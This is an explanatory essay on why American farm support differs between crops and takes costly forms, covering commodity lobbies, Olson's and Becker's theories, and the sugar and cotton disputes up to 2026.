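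Old laws partly explain the remaining differences in support among crops. The New Deal program set support prices for grains, cotton and tobacco, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Farm Bills and Farmers*. Grain and cotton growers still have programs today. When Congress replaced deficiency payments with fixed ones in 1996, it based each farm's payment on what its producers had received, or could have received, in 1990–95. Growers of other crops had no such record. *US Agricultural Policies Since 1995* describes how this method carried the old pattern of support into the new program.

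But some commodities gained price support and later lost it. During the Second World War, Congress extended mandatory price support to 14 more commodities, including turkeys and sweet potatoes, neither of which has it today. The wartime list comes close to a natural experiment, because many kinds of farmers got support within a few years and only some kept it. Deadweight cost may explain why sweet potatoes lost support. A proper test would check whether the commodities that kept their programs had fewer growers, less responsive supply or stronger processors than those that lost them.

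Processors may also influence policy directly. Alston, Carter and Wohlgenant (1989), in *Who Determines Farm Programs?*, argue that agribusiness interests help to explain why policies differ between commodities. Two later studies, by Kishore Gawande and Bernard Hoekman and by Rigoberto López, found that campaign contributions from agribusiness and food companies influenced American farm policy. Contributions are easier to observe than a lobby's strength, but they can be a result of policy as well as a cause, since a company has more reason to donate when a program is already worth a lot to it. Some support also goes to businesses other than farms, which a count of growers leaves out. The 2025 law, for example, raised a payment to textile mills from 3 to 5 cents for each pound of cotton they use.

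## How the American farm lobby split into commodity associations

In the 1930s and 1940s, Congress dealt mainly with general farm organizations, above all the Farm Bureau, which claimed to speak for all farmers. Since then it has relied more on commodity associations, which lobby for the producers of a single product, such as cotton or milk. These groups are smaller and more uniform, so Olson's theory suggests they should find it easier to act together.

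Many of the associations are older than this change, though some began under other names.

| Product | Association | Founded |
|---|---|---|
| Beef | National Live Stock Association | 1898 |
| Milk | National Milk Producers Federation | 1916 |
| Soybeans | American Soybean Association | 1920 |
| Sugar | American Sugar Cane League | 1922 |
| Cotton | National Cotton Council | 1938 |
| Wheat | National Association of Wheat Growers | 1950 |
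| Corn | National Corn Growers Association | 1957 |

Four of the seven existed before large-scale federal support began in 1933, so the change had as much to do with which groups Congress listened to as with the founding of new ones. Not all seven represent only farmers; the cotton council, for example, also represents ginners and merchants.

Living History Farm's *Ag Lobbies Washington* attributes the growth of commodity associations partly to farms becoming less diversified. Suppose a farmer grows 10,000 bushels of corn, feeds 8,000 to hogs and sells the rest. If policy raises the price of corn by 50 cents a bushel, the farmer gains $1,000. If one farmer grows the corn and another raises the hogs, the first gains $5,000 and the second loses $4,000. The net gain is the same, but the two farmers now have reason to join different lobbies.

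### High price supports or freer markets

During the Second World War, Congress raised price supports for the main crops to around 90 percent of parity, the price that would give a crop the same buying power as in 1909–14. Output then grew so fast that the government ran out of normal storage and put grain in abandoned movie theaters. By 1959, farm spending was the third-largest item in the federal budget, according to *The Price of Plenty* (Phillips 2022).

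The Farm Bureau wanted lower, "flexible" price supports. In 1947 its leadership passed from an Alabama cotton planter to an Iowa hog producer who favored them. Many corn growers expected to sell much more grain at lower prices, both abroad and as feed, because Americans were eating more meat. Southern cotton and tobacco growers expected lower prices to increase their sales only a little, so they preferred high supports, even if they had to limit their output in return.

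Suppose the prices of cotton and corn both fall by 20 percent. If buyers take only 5 percent more cotton, cotton growers' revenue falls by 16 percent. If buyers take 30 percent more corn, corn growers' revenue rises by 4 percent, though the extra corn also costs money to grow. A single organization could not easily represent both groups on prices, the most important question in farm policy.

### Livestock farmers against grain controls

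In 1962, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for mandatory limits on wheat and feed grains, mainly corn, in return for continued price support. Allen Ellender of Louisiana, who chaired the Senate agriculture committee, backed the plan. He and other southerners argued that cotton, tobacco and rice growers had accepted limits while corn and wheat growers ran up storage costs that threatened every farm program.

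Many corn growers opposed the limits because they preferred low support and the freedom to plant as much as they liked. Meat and dairy producers also objected, because scarcer grain would make feed more expensive. Southern livestock producers further complained that the plan would favor the Midwest's established corn growers and leave the South dependent on them for feed. Congress dropped the mandatory limits on feed grains and kept only the wheat plan, which two-thirds of participating wheat farmers had to approve.

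The Farm Bureau campaigned against the plan, and in May 1963 a little over half of the voters rejected it. The plan won majorities in the South and in the main wheat areas, but two-thirds of voters opposed it in parts of the Northeast and Midwest where farmers grew little wheat. Even growers of the same crop were therefore less uniform than a simple version of Olson's theory assumes.

Phillips cites surveys suggesting that the Farm Bureau's best argument was that Congress would offer a better deal if farmers voted no. Time's *Agriculture* reports that ten months after the vote, Congress passed a voluntary program with a support price of $2 a bushel. The Farm Bureau had won the vote, but the program provided more support than the bureau wanted.

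### Why Congress changed its advisers

In *Gaining Access*, the political scientist John Mark Hansen explains the rise of the associations by what legislators need from a lobby. He argues that members of Congress are unsure which policies will win votes at home, so they listen to lobbies that can tell them and can also praise them to the voters. A lobby gets this access if it does these things better than its rivals.

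There were some 8,600 farm organizations in the 1920s, too many for Congress to consult, according to a critic of farm subsidies who reviewed the book *Gaining Access* for FEE in 1992. The Farm Bureau was more useful than the others because it had many members in many regions. The elections of the 1930s then seemed to confirm its advice, since candidates who supported farm aid won far more often than they lost.

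In the 1950s the Farm Bureau became a worse guide to what farmers wanted, because it sought to cut programs that many of them liked. The commodity associations generally defended those programs and knew their details better. They also fit the structure of the House agriculture committee, which had a subcommittee for each major group of products.

Kennedy commissioned a poll of 600 midwestern farmers in 1959, and the results give Hansen's account some support. Most corn, hog, grain and livestock producers belonged to no farm organization, and only a quarter of those who did belong thought their organization did a very good job. Dairy farmers were the only group in which most belonged to the Farm Bureau or the Farmers Union.

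The Farm Bureau still had more than 1.6 million member families when, according to Time, people jokingly called it "The American Corn Bureau." Olson's by-product theory helps explain how it could lose influence while keeping its members. If people join for the insurance, the size of the membership is a poor guide to how they will vote. Hansen's account is harder to separate from the view that politicians help farmers without being asked. Congress may have turned to the commodity associations because the associations knew what voters wanted, or because they asked for programs that legislators already wanted to keep.

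### Easier agreement, but much the same free riding

Suppose a higher cotton price would bring $100 million to 10,000 growers, or $10,000 each. In a general organization of a million farmers, the average gain would be $100, and 990,000 members would gain nothing. Some of them might lose. A cotton association can campaign for the higher price without persuading the other farmers.

But the split does not change how much an individual cotton grower gains by contributing. Each would get $10,000 from the higher price whichever organization won it, and 10,000 growers are still a latent group. Splitting makes it much easier for growers to agree on what to ask for, but does little to get them to pay for the lobbying.

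The associations' demands are consistent with this. In 1985 the pork producers mainly asked Congress for a compulsory checkoff, and the cattlemen soon asked for one too.

### The 1985 farm bill

In the early 1980s, 128 organizations had lobbyists in Washington who regularly worked on farm policy. Browne's *Private interests, public policy, and American agriculture* (1988) drew on extensive interviews with lobbyists, executives and activists during and just after the debates over the 1985 farm bill.

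Each association knew its own program well and concentrated on improving it. Wheat and corn growers made a pact, as did sugar and dairy producers, but these pacts covered only particular provisions of farm policy. Browne concluded in *Lobbyists, Private Interests and the 1985 Farm Bill* that the commodity groups were good at influencing individual provisions but had "a near total incapacity as agents for policy change."

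Some of the associations worked against each other. Chicken companies disliked programs that made feed grain more expensive. Cattle producers objected to a dairy policy that sent surplus cows to slaughter, where the meat competed with theirs. Both groups favored free trade, except where imports threatened their own sales.

The Farm Bureau tried to restore its leadership by negotiating a joint proposal with several associations. They agreed on some basic levels of price support, though not for dairy, and on little else. The Farm Bureau then had trouble finding a member of Congress to sponsor the proposal.

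Before the debate began, most farm groups had opposed simply extending the existing law. Since they could not agree on a replacement, Congress in 1985 lowered the minimum prices but kept the payments that supplemented farmers' incomes. Browne doubts that the associations could have protected those payments without protests by indebted farmers, whose small local groups were much less formally organized but put pressure on legislators at home. The protesters lacked the experience in Washington to negotiate the details.

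### Votes from outside farming

No crop has enough growers to carry a bill through Congress. farmdoc daily (2018) describes the farm bill as a coalition of corn, cotton and wheat interests that later allied with supporters of food aid for the poor. Clawson, writing for Resources for the Future, judged that the 1965 farm law would not have passed in the same form without urban votes. According to the review of Hansen's book, when urban support weakened in the 1960s, rural legislators offered to fund food stamps in exchange for it. They also put the crop programs into a single bill, so growers of one crop had a reason to defend the programs for others.

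Under this arrangement, a wheat grower may have to accept a sugar program that makes food more expensive. Every group also has to consider how its demands affect the votes it needs from the other groups.

Farm groups' allies in Congress can change. Brock's *Farmed Out* uses more than two decades of lobbying data to argue that polarization has given interest groups more influence over policy, particularly among their partisan allies. In 2025, Congress raised farm support and cut food stamps in the same law, with no Democratic votes. Farm groups did not need the old exchange of votes for farm support and food stamps that year, but they may need it again if Democrats control Congress.

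### Which farmers gained

Browne and Paik (1994), in *Farmers and the U.S. Congress*, found that small crops with weak lobbies could also get legislators' attention, so the strength of an association did not determine who got help. They interviewed legislators or their staff in 113 congressional offices, most of them outside the agriculture committees, about the farm and food issues they had worked on. In 74 percent of the offices, the legislator had recently tried to win at least one benefit specifically for farmers. Cherry growers and producers of ornamental plants were as likely to get this kind of help as milk and sugar producers.

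Browne and Paik also tried to predict which legislators would help farmers from the share of farm workers in a district, its population density and its share of blue-collar workers. The prediction was right for 74 percent of legislators, no better than assuming that all of them would help. Legislators explained that farmers were vocal and easy to help, often needing only a small change to an existing program. But the study counted efforts to help without measuring their value, so a minor rule change for cherries could count the same as a sugar quota worth more than a billion dollars.

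Sheingate (2000), in *The Rise of the Agricultural Welfare State*, argues that competition among many interest groups made American farm support easier to cut. The main example is the 1996 law that replaced price-linked payments with fixed ones, but that cut did not last, because Congress brought back price-linked payments in 2002. The deep cuts in support prices for wheat, corn and cotton after the early 1950s are better evidence against a general gain from the split into commodity associations, because they came while the associations were replacing the Farm Bureau as Congress's main advisers.

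The split probably strengthened growers who already had a support program, wanted much the same thing and could get it without raising other farmers' costs. It did less for grain and livestock producers, whose interests often conflict, and made it harder for farmers to agree on any broad reform. It may still have kept total support higher, because the organization that lost influence had wanted to cut it.

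### Dividing the latest emergency aid

On December 31, 2025, the government announced how it would divide $11 billion of a $12 billion aid program (farmdoc daily 2026). Growers received a fixed amount per planted acre. The rates below come from USDA, and the totals are estimates based on approximate 2025 acreage.

| Crop | Payment per acre | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | $132.89 | $0.4 billion |
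| Cotton | $117.35 | $1.1 billion |
| Oats | $81.75 | Small |
| Corn | $44.36 | $4.4 billion |
| Wheat | $39.35 | $1.8 billion |
| Soybeans | $30.88 | $2.5 billion |

The formula for the rates seems to have mattered more than pressure from each association, even though the rates appear to favor rice and cotton, which have far fewer growers than corn or soybeans. The department based the rates on estimated losses per acre, and rice in particular costs much more to grow than soybeans. Oats also had a high rate, despite being a minor crop without a powerful lobby.

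Lobbying could still have influenced the choice of formula. Payments based on lost exports would have favored soybean growers, who lost most of their Chinese sales for much of 2025. The president of the American Soybean Association told Agri-Pulse that the payment rate would probably not keep soybean farmers solvent.

Growers of fruit, vegetables and other specialty crops did not get their rates until July 2026, when the department set aside $1.625 billion for them, according to AgriNews' *USDA finalizes specialty crop bridge payments* (2026). High Plains Journal's *Trump administration announces $8 billion harvest fuel relief program* (2026) reports that the administration announced another $8 billion in October to help farmers with rising costs. Rice again had the highest rate, at $52 an acre, according to Farm Policy News' *USDA’s Harvest Fuel Relief Payment Rates led by Rice* (2026),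 perhaps because rice growers use fuel to pump water.

When crops compete for a fixed sum, a small crop has an advantage even if its lobby is no better organized. Adding $10 an acre for rice would have cost about $30 million in the first program. The same increase for soybeans would have cost about $800 million, more than twice what all rice growers received.

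## Why farm support takes costly forms

Most farm support changes behavior by raising prices, limiting output or rewarding production, and other people lose more than farmers gain. Anderson and colleagues cite an estimate that farm policies caused 70 percent of the worldwide loss from distortions to trade in goods in 2004, although farm products made up only 6 percent of that trade. The emergency payments of December 2025 were different because the government announced them after the harvest, when they could not change what farmers had grown that year.

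The use of costly forms of farm support is hard to reconcile with Becker's efficient redistribution hypothesis, which predicts that the cheapest methods will win because taxpayers have less reason to resist them.

### What farmers gain for each dollar others lose

To test the hypothesis, economists need to know how wasteful each form of support is. Gardner (1983), in *Efficient Redistribution through Commodity Markets*, measured the deadweight loss for each dollar transferred between consumers and producers. Dividing farmers' gain by the combined loss of consumers and taxpayers gives the same information. If farmers gain $80 million and consumers and taxpayers lose $100 million, farmers gain 80 cents for each dollar the others lose.

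Suppose farmers sell 100 million bushels of a crop at $10 each, and the government wants to make them $210 million better off. If the price rose 10 percent, farmers would grow 5 percent more and buyers would take 2.5 percent less.

With a direct payment, the government guarantees farmers $12 a bushel. They grow 110 million bushels, which buyers will take only if the market price falls to $6. The treasury pays the other $6 a bushel, or $660 million. Buyers gain $420 million from the lower price, so buyers and the treasury together lose $240 million.

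With a production quota, the government limits output to about 94 million bushels, and the price rises to about $12.26. Buyers lose about $220 million.

With a price support, the government promises farmers $12 a bushel and buys whatever goes unsold. Farmers grow 110 million bushels, buyers take 95 million, and the government pays $180 million for the remaining 15 million. Buyers lose another $195 million from the higher price. If the surplus rots, the total cost to taxpayers and buyers is $375 million.

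The table also gives the results when the responses are swapped, so that a 10 percent rise in price increases output by 2.5 percent and cuts purchases by 5 percent. Farmers gain $210 million in every case.

| Method | Loss to others, supply more responsive | Farmers' gain per dollar lost | Loss to others, demand more responsive | Farmers' gain per dollar lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | $240 million | 88 cents | $218 million | 96 cents |
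| Production quota | $220 million | 96 cents | $278 million | 76 cents |
| Price support, surplus wasted | $375 million | 56 cents | $379 million | 55 cents |

Whether the direct payment or the quota is more wasteful depends on whether supply or demand responds more to price. A payment is wasteful because it leads farmers to grow extra output that costs more to produce than it is worth to buyers, and this extra output is larger when supply is responsive. A quota is wasteful because people go without food they would have bought at the old price. When demand is responsive, the government has to cut output by 15 percent to raise farmers' incomes enough. The price support is the most wasteful in both cases because nobody eats the surplus, though it would waste less if the government could sell or donate the food.

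The size of the transfer also matters, because a quota can bring farmers only a limited amount, while a direct payment has no such limit. In the market with responsive demand, the most a quota can bring them is $250 million. A quota tighter than the one that achieves this would cut output below the level a monopolist would choose, and farmers would gain less.

The ranking also depends on the cost of raising taxes. Alston and James (2002), in *The Incidence of Agricultural Policy*, consider it plausible that each dollar of tax revenue causes an additional loss of 10 to 25 cents, mainly because people change how much they work. In the market with responsive demand, the direct payment costs the treasury $323 million. An additional loss of 20 cents per dollar raises the total loss to others from $218 million to about $282 million, slightly more than under the quota. Restricting output may therefore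 cost others less than paying farmers directly.

Governments can also combine methods. If the government in the example held output at 100 million bushels and paid farmers $2.10 per bushel, farmers would gain $210 million and taxpayers would lose the same amount, not counting the cost of raising the tax. American grain programs combined payments with limits on planting, which gives the hypothesis some support.

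American tobacco quotas are another seemingly wasteful policy that may have benefited the country that adopted it. The quotas raised the price that foreign buyers paid, and Alston and James cite several studies that found a net gain to the United States because the extra money from abroad outweighed the losses at home. An export tax would have been a better way to get this gain, but the Constitution forbids one.

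Other programs look worse. In *Political economic markets*, Rausser (1982) cites estimates that American dairy policy cost consumers $43.2 billion in 1970–80 and brought producers $33 billion, or 76 cents for each dollar lost. Gardner's estimates for the main programs of 1985 imply a return of 74 cents per dollar in the short run but only about 47 cents in the long run, because competition from new investment erodes much of the gain.

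Low figures alone do not refute the hypothesis, because every available alternative might have been worse. Salhofer's *Efficient income redistribution for a small country using optimal combined instruments* tests this for bread grains in Austria. It compares actual policy with the cheapest way to help farmers using the instruments the government was already using, and finds that actual policy wasted 464 million schillings.

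Rausser and de Gorter (1988), in *Endogenizing policy in models of agricultural markets*, reject the hypothesis but also describe how a wasteful program can be part of a useful bargain. Suppose publicly funded research raises output by 10 percent and the price falls by 20 percent. Farmers' revenue drops by 12 percent, so they may oppose the research even though consumers gain a great deal. A price support can win their consent, and together the two policies may leave both groups better off. This explains why farmers might receive compensation, but not why they receive it through prices instead of in cash.

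### Transfers in disguise

Gordon Tullock, an American economist, thought governments often grant favors in roundabout ways because voters would object to an open gift. In *The Political Economy of Administered Decisions* (1997), he used the American ban on Mexican avocados as an example. Officials defended the ban as a way to keep pests out of American groves, but it also covered Alaska, which had no groves to protect, and it let American growers charge more. Tullock accepted that plant quarantines can have real benefits. This makes them useful for hiding favors, because a voter can't easily tell a necessary quarantine from one that serves only avocado growers.

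*On the Form of Transfers to Special Interests* (Coate and Morris, 1995) showed that this can work even if voters are fully rational. In its model, voters see what a politician does but don't know whether the policy is needed. They also don't know whether the politician cares about the public or wants to help a special interest.

Suppose 80 of every 100 politicians are public-spirited, and a farm program is useful half the time. Public-spirited politicians adopt it only when it is useful, so 40 of them do. The 20 who are not public-spirited always adopt it. A voter who sees the program therefore puts the chance that the politician is public-spirited at 40 in 60, or 67 percent, and prefers the politician to a challenger whose chance of being public-spirited is 60 percent. If the politician gave farmers cash instead, voters would know it was a favor, and the challenger would win. A politician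 who wants to help farmers and stay in office will choose the program, even if cash would cost the public much less.

*Inefficient Redistribution* raises two objections to this explanation. First, a policy can disguise a transfer to farmers only if it might sometimes be useful, and few economists think that too little labor and land would go into farming without price supports. Second, the disguise fails if the government could tax farmers afterward. A politician who only wanted to correct a market failure could tax away what farmers gained, so choosing not to would reveal that the policy was meant to enrich them.

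The argument that farm programs stabilize prices partly answers the objection about usefulness. A government that buys grain when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive may help consumers as well as farmers. While prices are low, though, voters see only the purchases and cannot tell this program from one that only props prices up. Gardner points out that the test is whether the government later sells as much as it bought. In 1977 the United States set up a grain reserve meant to stabilize prices, but then turned it into a price support by raising the price at which grain entered the reserve and adding limits on planting.

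### How a subsidy can preserve a group's votes

In the model in *Inefficient Redistribution*, farmers prefer a wasteful subsidy because it keeps up their numbers, on which their political power depends, and not because it hides the support. Their numbers matter because today's government cannot bind later governments to keep supporting them.

Suppose a country lasts two years and has 45,000 farmers and 45,000 factory workers. Farmers can tax each factory worker $10,000 a year as long as farmers make up about half of the population. Farming pays $12,000 a year less than factory work. Another 10,000 young people are choosing an occupation, which they can't change later, and they pay no tax in the year they start work.

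If the farmers divide the tax money among themselves, each gets $10,000 in the first year. All the young people go to the factories. In the second year farmers are only 45 percent of the population, so they lose their power and get nothing.

The farmers could instead have the government pay a subsidy to anyone who farms, including newcomers. A young person who chooses farming gives up $24,000 in earnings over the two years. If farmers stay in power, that person receives $10,000 in the second year and avoids a $10,000 tax. A subsidy of $4,000 in the first year covers the difference. If 5,000 young people join, farmers make up half the population and keep their power.

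The newcomers' subsidies cost $20 million, which leaves each original farmer about $9,560 in the first year. The original farmers each receive another $10,000 in the second year, so they end up with nearly twice as much as if they had kept all the money for themselves. The country loses $120 million in output because 5,000 people work where they produce less.

Everyone could be better off if all the young people took factory jobs and the government kept paying the original farmers. But once farmers had become a minority, nobody could make the government keep paying. Farmers can't get an enforceable contract for the payments, so they need votes to secure them.

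A group's size is therefore partly its own choice, whereas Olson and Becker mostly treat it as given. Farmers don't want everyone to join, because if all 10,000 young people did, each farmer would receive only about $8,200 in the second year. The plan also depends on what young people expect each other to do, since one who thinks few others will join has no reason to accept $4,000. Farmers might then have to offer much more or be unable to attract anyone.

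Farm subsidies often depend on output or land, perhaps because cash payments would attract too many people. In *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, Tullock (1986) describes how Alaska considered giving its oil revenue to residents in cash, then realized that other Americans would move there for a share. A cash payment to every farmer could likewise attract people who bought a tiny plot and called themselves farmers. Paying by the bushel keeps most of them out, but it encourages real farmers to grow too much.

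The same argument applies to farmers who might leave. If they can easily use their skills elsewhere, keeping them takes a larger subsidy. Groups with completely secure power, or with none, have no reason to pay for additional members. The model therefore predicts this kind of waste only when a group's power is in doubt, for example when an industry is shrinking.

The best historical example is France in the early 1960s. The government wanted lower farm prices and fewer small farms. The large farmers who controlled the FNSEA opposed this, and *Inefficient Redistribution* cites a contemporary account that high prices helped them by keeping small farmers and their votes in farming. In 1995, after Europe had cut its support prices, France adopted a goal of establishing 15,000 young farmers a year. It is hard to tell how much the large farmers were motivated by votes, though, because high prices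 also brought them the most money.

The American example is weaker. Around 1949 the Farm Bureau helped defeat the Brannan Plan, which would have let some farm prices fall and paid farmers the difference. Acemoglu and Robinson interpret this as another attempt to keep up the number of farmers. But the Farm Bureau's leaders also wanted lower price supports, which were unlikely to keep more people in farming.

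### Decoupled payments and their partial reversal

In 1996 the United States replaced deficiency payments with fixed payments, which farmers could receive while planting almost anything, or nothing. The same law ended the annual requirement to idle land. Becker's theory explains the direction of this change well, because the new payments wasted less. High crop prices probably explain the timing better, because they meant farmers would get more from fixed payments than from the old program.

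When prices fell in 1998, Congress added emergency payments. In 2002 it returned to price-linked payments. This was only a partial reversal, because Congress kept the fixed payments and based the new ones on past acreage, so farmers did not have to plant a crop to receive them. But the law also let landowners update their acreage records. Farmers who had planted more of a supported crop could therefore receive more, and others learned that what they planted now might count toward payments under the next law. Becker's theory does not explain why Congress weakened a cheaper method already in place. The view that politicians respond to falling incomes explains it better.

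The return to price-linked payments also fits Coate and Morris's argument. Voters find it hard to judge how much help farmers need when prices are low, but they can easily see that a check in a good year is a gift. Farm incomes were very high in the years before Congress abolished the fixed payments in 2014, and newspapers had reported that some of the money went to people who didn't farm. The advantage of disguise does not explain why Congress chose such open payments in 1996, or why they lasted 18 years.

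The model in which subsidies preserve votes fits the United States poorly. Under the model, farmers should have opposed the 1996 law, since it kept paying people who stopped growing crops. Farmers were also only about 2 percent of the population by then, so keeping a few thousand more families in farming could have changed few elections. The model would fit better if those families lived in closely contested districts, but then farmers would need to care where newcomers settled, not just how many there were.

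Europe went further with decoupling. From 2005 its governments began to replace most payments for particular crops and animals with a single payment based on what each farm had received in 2000–02. This is the strongest case for efficient redistribution, because farmers kept most of their income while the incentive to overproduce fell. But competition between farmers and taxpayers may not have caused the change. World trade rules put fewer limits on decoupled payments, and the European Union was negotiating a new trade agreement and preparing to admit ten countries, many with large farm populations.

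The European payment was decoupled from production but not from land. Recipients had to keep farmland in good condition, so someone who gave up the land could not keep collecting the payment. Since 2015 young farmers have received an additional payment. Both rules make sense if farm groups want to keep up their numbers. Governments also attached environmental conditions, which may have brought real benefits or made the payments easier to defend. Nearly all member states later chose to link part of their payments to products such as beef and milk again. Governments said they wanted to protect struggling types of farming. Acemoglu and Robinson would expect this, but Becker's theory gives no reason to do it in such a costly way.

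In the United States, much of the support moved into crop insurance. Congress raised the subsidies several times from the 1990s on, and the government now pays about 60 percent of the average premium, as well as part of the insurance companies' costs. If insurance costs $20 an acre on safe land and $60 on land that often floods, a 60 percent subsidy is worth $12 an acre on the safe land and $36 on the risky land. This encourages farmers to plant where crops are most likely to fail. Farmers also have to plant every year to get the subsidy.

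A cash payment would avoid this waste, so crop insurance is hard to explain as efficient redistribution unless private insurers would leave farmers badly exposed. They might, because a drought can ruin thousands of farms at once. That possibility makes the program a good disguise for a transfer to farmers, in Coate and Morris's sense, because voters can't easily tell how much of the subsidy corrects a real problem. Supporters also argued that insurance would replace emergency aid, but Congress and the administration have kept providing both.

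Insurance gives people some reason to stay in farming, and new farmers get a larger subsidy. But most of the money goes to farms that already grow a lot, and can help them buy out their neighbors. If farm groups mainly wanted to preserve their numbers, they would have better ways to do it.

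## Food manufacturers, exporters and taxpayer groups as opponents

People eat much of their sugar in candy, bread and cereal, and the companies that make these foods have lobbyists, as farmers do. Most accounts of farm support instead set organized farmers against consumers who are too numerous to organize. MPR News' *Senate votes to continue sugar subsidies* (2012) reports that Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, a leading sugar-beet state, said in a debate that year that a $1 candy bar contains about two cents' worth of sugar. She meant that sugar policy hardly affects shoppers. But a company that sells a billion of these bars a year would spend about $20 million on sugar, and would save almost $7 million if the price fell by a third.

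The company may have less reason to lobby than that figure suggests. Its American rivals pay the same high price for sugar, so they can all charge more for candy. If the company recovers $5 million of the $7 million by raising prices, unorganized shoppers pay that $5 million and the company has only $2 million left to lobby over. Its stake is larger where it competes with candy made abroad from cheaper sugar, which may be why food manufacturers talk so much about factory jobs moving overseas.

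### Allies on both sides of the sugar fight

During debate on the 2014 farm bill, the trade associations of bakers, candy makers and sweetener users made sugar their top legislative priority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sugar Provisions of the 2014 Farm Bill*. Food and drink companies also worked with consumer and business groups in the Coalition for Sugar Reform.

The Farm Bureau, the Farmers Union and 17 developing countries sided with the growers. The countries held rights to sell sugar in the United States at the high American price, so reform could have cost them money. Under an ordinary tariff, they would probably have opposed the program.

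Corn-syrup producers also gained from expensive sugar, as Gardner pointed out. Their product divided sugar buyers. Coca-Cola and Pepsi had switched their main American drinks to corn syrup by the mid-1980s. Drink makers still had some interest in reform, because cheaper sugar would push down the price of corn syrup, but candy makers had fewer alternatives to sugar.

Both sides of the sugar debate claimed to represent the many against a few large companies. In 2013 the growers' lobby said reform would benefit "only a handful" of multinational food companies, according to Southeast AgNet's *American Sugar Alliance* (2013). Five years later the sugar users blamed a defeat on a "handful of sugar mega-processors," as Perishable News' *Alliance For Fair Sugar Policy Disappointed In Sugar Program Reform Outcome* (2018) reports. Each had a point, but because large companies led both campaigns, having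 few members can't explain why the growers' side kept winning.

### The votes on sugar reform

The 1996 count comes from the League of Conservation Voters' *1996 Scorecard Vote*, the 2012 and 2013 counts from the Congressional Research Service, and the 2018 count from Agri-Pulse.

| Year | Chamber | Proposal | For reform | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | House | Phase out the program over five years | 208 | 217 |
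| 2012 | Senate | Phase out the program within three years | 46 | 50 |
| 2012 | Senate | Undo most of the changes made in 2008 | 46 | 53 |
| 2013 | Senate | Lower the minimum prices and loosen supply limits | 45 | 54 |
| 2013 | House | Lower the minimum prices and loosen supply limits | 206 | 221 |
| 2013 | House | Ask negotiators to allow extra imports earlier in the year | 192 | 212 |
| 2018 | House | End limits on domestic sales and lower the minimum prices | 137 | 278 |

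Five members could have reversed the result by changing sides in 1996, compared with 71 in 2018. The 2018 proposal was fairly moderate, since it left the import restrictions in place, and the numbers of growers and candy makers had changed little since 2013.

What happened inside Congress better explains the amendment's defeat. Mike Conaway, the Republican chairman of the House agriculture committee, warned that the amendment could cause the whole farm bill to fail, including changes to food stamps that party leaders wanted, and he called in favors to defeat it. The committee's top Democrat, Collin Peterson, represented a large sugar-growing district. He opposed the bill as a whole but told fellow Democrats that "the only thing I cared about was sugar." Of the 187 Democrats who voted, 146 sided with the growers. Candy companies can hire as many lobbyists as sugar cooperatives, but they are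 much less likely to have a committee leader who will use goodwill built up over years to help them.

### From fighting the program to bargaining over it

The sugar users then asked for less. In 2023 their alliance sought only "reasonable targeted changes," according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Alliance for Fair Sugar Policy urges policymakers to modernize sugar program* (2023). In 2024 the alliance and the candy makers' association praised proposals to support domestic production and streamline imports, as BakeryandSnacks' *Sugar and confectionery trade groups commend Farm Bill progress* (2024) reports. They thanked two legislators, including Senator Debbie Stabenow, whom the growers had thanked in 2013 for helping to defeat reform.

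The American Sugar Alliance's *Statement on the Farm, Food, and National Security Act* (2026) says that the House committee's 2024 sugar provisions became law in 2025. The law raised minimum sugar prices, yet *NCA welcomes key US legislation providing backing for sugar producers* (Barston, 2025) reports that the candy makers' association was among the groups that welcomed it. The candy makers may have preferred more predictable imports to another losing campaign, especially if they could pass on much of the cost.

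Members of the House filed 371 amendments to the 2026 farm bill, and none of the summaries listed by the House Rules Committee includes a proposal to change the sugar program (*H.R. 7567*, 2026). The House passed the bill by 224 to 200 (NOTUS, *The House Passed Its Farm Bill After a Republican Schism*, 2026). In August the Senate agriculture committee rejected its own version over food stamps (Roll Call, *Farm bill rejected in partisan split over food stamp cost-sharing*, 2026). Sugar growers want more protection, and 112 members of Congress asked for stronger limits on imports in a letter (Western Ag Network, *Sugar Producers Thankful for Bipartisan Support Amid Immense Challenges*).

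Organized businesses also settled for part of what they wanted in 1985. The program that idled a fifth of American cropland in 1983 had hurt farm suppliers, livestock producers who bought feed, and firms that handled crops. Many of them wanted Congress to give up large-scale production controls. Congress kept its power to idle land but lowered the minimum prices, so the businesses got cheaper grain while taxpayers paid to protect farmers' returns. This supports Becker's claim that pressure from payers affects policy, but here the pressure mostly moved the cost to taxpayers, who were less organized.

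### Brazil and American cotton

RealClearBooks' *Was Mancur Olson Wrong?* asks why the United States has a National Cotton Council but no National Anti-Cotton Council. Cotton subsidies averaged almost $2 billion a year from 1995 to 2011, or about $7 per American, so few people had reason to start one. Brazil's cotton growers had more reason to oppose the subsidies, which encouraged American farmers to grow more cotton and pushed down the world price.

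Brazil brought a case at the World Trade Organization in 2002, and its growers' association helped pay the lawyers. In 2005 the organization's appeals body largely agreed with Brazil. It found that price-linked subsidies had depressed the world price, and that payments to exporters and textile mills for using American cotton broke trade rules outright. Congress ended those payments in 2006 but left most other cotton support in place. (From 2008 it paid mills for using cotton from any country, which met the objection and kept the money coming.)

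In 2009, arbitrators gave Brazil permission to retaliate against the United States. Brazil put the value of its retaliation for 2010 at $829 million, of which $591 million would come from higher tariffs on 102 American products, including cars and wheat. For the rest, it threatened to suspend American patents and copyrights.

$829 million is less than $3 per American. But the tariffs alone averaged almost $6 million for each product on the list. Car makers and drug companies that had never followed cotton policy could now lose money because of it, and they already had lobbyists. A foreign government can therefore create organized opposition to a subsidy inside the country that pays it.

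Under a 2010 agreement, the American government sent $147.3 million a year to a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and in return Brazil held off its retaliation. American taxpayers were now supporting cotton growers in both countries. The House voted in 2011 to stop the payments to Brazil, but the ban did not become law. The payments ended in 2013, and the United States settled the dispute in 2014 with a final $300 million.

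The case had some effect on American growers. The 2014 farm law excluded cotton from the main price-linked payments and offered growers a new insurance program instead. In 2018, however, Congress made cotton eligible again by treating unginned cotton as a separate commodity. The exporters had escaped the tariffs, so they had little reason to keep fighting the subsidy.

### Opponents who work for a cause

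Taxpayer, free-market and environmental groups have a free-rider problem of their own, because the end of a subsidy is also a collective good. Many depend on members who give because they believe in the cause, and on patrons such as foundations and wealthy donors. In the 1980s the political scientist Jack Walker found that most citizen groups had started with money from patrons. Companies that would gain from reform can donate too, so it is hard to tell how much of the opposition is independent of them.

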